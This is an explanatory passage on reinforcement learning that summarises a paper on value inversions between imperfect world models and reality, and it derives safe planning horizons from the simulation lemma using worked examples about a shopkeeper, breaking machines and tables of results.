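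Value equivalence requires a model to give the right values, but an agent only needs the model to rank policies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines two models as *exploitable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If one of the models is the real world, this disagreement is a value inversion.

The main theorem has three conditions.

1. Neither model gives every policy the same value.
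2. The two models don't rank all the policies identically.
3. The set of policies is rich enough to contain some policy together with every policy that differs from it only slightly, in any combination of its probabilities.

If all three conditions hold, the theorem guarantees that the set contains at least one value inversion. The second condition alone wouldn't guarantee this, because two rankings can differ only in that one has a tie where the other ranks one option above the other.

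The proof is based on small changes to a policy. If a change makes the policy better in one model and worse in the other, the two models rank the policies just before and just after it in opposite orders. If there is no such change anywhere in the set, every small improvement in one model is also an improvement in the other. The proof shows that the two models must then rank all policies identically, which the second condition rules out.

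A hypothetical shopkeeper chooses the share of Saturdays, *p*, and the share of Sundays, *q*, on which she opens. She earns $100 on either day, but her model predicts $110 for Sundays. Her average weekly income is 100*p* + 100*q*, while her model predicts 100*p* + 110*q*.

| Policy | Real income | Income in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Open on 50% of Saturdays and 50% of Sundays | $100 | $105 |
| Open on 29% of Saturdays and 70% of Sundays | $99 | $106 |
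| Always open on both days | $200 | $210 |

The first two policies are a value inversion, but they differ by only a dollar in the model and a dollar in reality. No inverted pair in this example could differ by more than $5 in both. The inversion also doesn't change what the shopkeeper does, because always opening on both days is best in the model and in reality. The theorem implies that an inversion exists, but not that it is large or that an agent looking for the best policy will choose the policy in the pair that is actually worse.

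The paper also proves that inversions remain even if the agent considers only policies close to the best. But these inversions can't do much harm. If every policy under consideration really earns within $1 of the best one, choosing the wrong one loses at most $1.

The theorem doesn't cover an agent with a short list of options, such as a driver with three routes. For short lists, the paper looks for pairs of models that differ in their ranking but contain no inversion, and shows that some lists have no such pairs. This is harmless in the paper's own example, though the paper presents it as bad news. In the example, a different action earns a point in each of two situations. The agent can always take the right action, always take the wrong one, or take the same action everywhere and be right in one situation. The ranking of these policies doesn't depend on how the agent moves between the situations,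 so any model gets it right.

The same theorem applies to an agent that has a correct model but an imperfect measure of its goal, as when a school judges its teaching by exam results. Under the same conditions, two measures that rank policies differently also contain an inversion. Scoring well on an imperfect measure while doing badly at the real goal is called *reward hacking*.

### How far ahead a model can safely plan

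Small inversions are hard to avoid, so the paper also covers when large ones are impossible. If *e* is the largest inversion the agent will tolerate, the model counts as safe when no two policies differ by more than *e* in the model and by more than *e* in the opposite direction in the world.

The answer depends on the *simulation lemma*, a result that Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002 and that limits how far a policy's simulated value can be from its real value. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1 per step. Let *d* be the model's largest one-step error, meaning the largest share of probability that it puts on the wrong next situation, for any situation and action. Let *h* = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon, which is also the total value of earning 1 at every step. A version of the lemma that Sam Lobel and Ronald Parr proved in 2024 gives

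largest gap between simulated and real value = *h* − *h* ÷ [1 + (*h* − 1) × *d*].

Suppose a machine gives 1 point per step and the effective horizon is 11. In the agent's model the machine never breaks, so it is worth 11 points. In reality it has a 1 per cent chance of breaking at each step and gives no points after that. Its true value is therefore 11 ÷ 1.1 = 10 points, so the model overestimates its value by 1. With an effective horizon of 101, the same chance of breaking would reduce the value from 101 to 50.5.

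If two policies are inverted by more than *e* both ways, the model's errors about them must add up to more than 2*e*, so at least one error must exceed *e*. An inversion that large is therefore impossible if the gap in the lemma is no more than *e*. Solving for the horizon gives the *safe horizon*:

*H* = [(1 + *e*) + √((1 − *e*)² + 4*e*/*d*)] ÷ 2.

With *e* = 1 and *d* = 0.01, this is (2 + √400) ÷ 2 = 11 steps. The formula can't guarantee more steps without further assumptions. Suppose a second machine never breaks, but the model attributes the first machine's 1 per cent chance of breaking to the second. At a horizon of 11, the model ranks the first machine 1 point ahead when the second is really 1 point ahead. At any longer horizon, both leads are larger than 1 point.

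The middle column of the table shows how slowly the safe horizon grows if the agent always tolerates an inversion of 1 point. The last column uses the same lemma with a tolerated inversion equal to a tenth of the horizon.

| Largest one-step error | Safe horizon, tolerating 1 point | Safe horizon, tolerating a tenth of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 steps | 12 steps |
| 0.001 | 33 steps | 112 steps |
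| 0.0001 | 101 steps | 1,112 steps |

In the middle column, making the model a hundred times as accurate lets the agent plan only about nine times as far. This is partly because a loss limit of one point gets stricter as the horizon grows. One point is about 9 per cent of the most an agent can earn over a horizon of 11, but only 1 per cent over a horizon of 101. If the limit were instead a fixed percentage of that maximum, the same gain in accuracy would make the safe horizon about 92 times as long.

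A model that counts as "safe" can also lead to larger losses than the word suggests. Suppose the model gives both machines a 1 per cent chance of breaking, while the first really has a 2 per cent chance and the second never breaks. At a horizon of 11, the model gives both a value of 10, so the agent might pick either. The real values are about 9.2 and 11, so an agent that picks the first machine loses about 1.8 points. This doesn't count as an inversion of more than 1, because the model's value for the first machine isn't much higher than its value for the second. The lemma limits such losses to 2*e*.

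### Why real systems can often plan further

The safe horizon is a worst-case guarantee. With the two machines, the worst case occurs only if the model's errors about them point in opposite directions, the model is wrong at every step, and the agent cannot recover from a breakdown. But a robot that stumbles can often regain its balance, and its model may be wrong in similar ways about all the policies it compares.

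The lemma also doesn't distinguish near misses from large errors. If a model assigns probability 1 to there being 840 fish next week, and there are 837, its one-step error is 1, the maximum. Its safe horizon is then only 1 + *e*, or 2 steps if the agent tolerates an inversion of 1. But the Freshman's forecasts stayed close to the real population for about five weeks, even though his errors grew chaotically.

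*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares the guarantee with the largest inversions in small invented worlds that have three situations and an effective horizon of 10. Each policy in this comparison uses the same probabilities in every situation, so a wider set of policies might contain larger inversions.

| Largest one-step error | Largest inversion allowed by the lemma | Largest inversion found |
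|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 5.58 | none |
| 0.64 | 8.52 | 4.35 |
| 0.81 | 8.79 | 0.66 |

The model with an error of 0.81 is the least accurate of the three, but its largest inversion is much smaller than that of the model with an error of 0.64. The largest error sets only an upper limit on how large an inversion can be.

To use the guarantee, an agent has to know *d*, the model's largest error in any situation. This is hard to measure because it includes situations the agent has never visited. Dyna-Q's model of the shortcut maze was wrong about only a few moves around the new gap, but completely wrong about those, so *d* was 1. Dyna-Q could not have discovered this by following its usual path. The results also assume that the number of situations is finite and that the agent can observe them fully, which excludes most robots and nearly all decisions about other people.

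An agent that can't improve its model can still reduce inversions by planning less far ahead. The paper notes that its result fits the work of Nan Jiang and colleagues, who found in 2015 that a planner with little data should use a shorter horizon. But a shorter horizon only protects the agent's ranking of policies over that period. Even with a perfect model, if the government that raised inflation to 6 per cent had planned only one year ahead, it would have been right about that year and still regretted the policy later.
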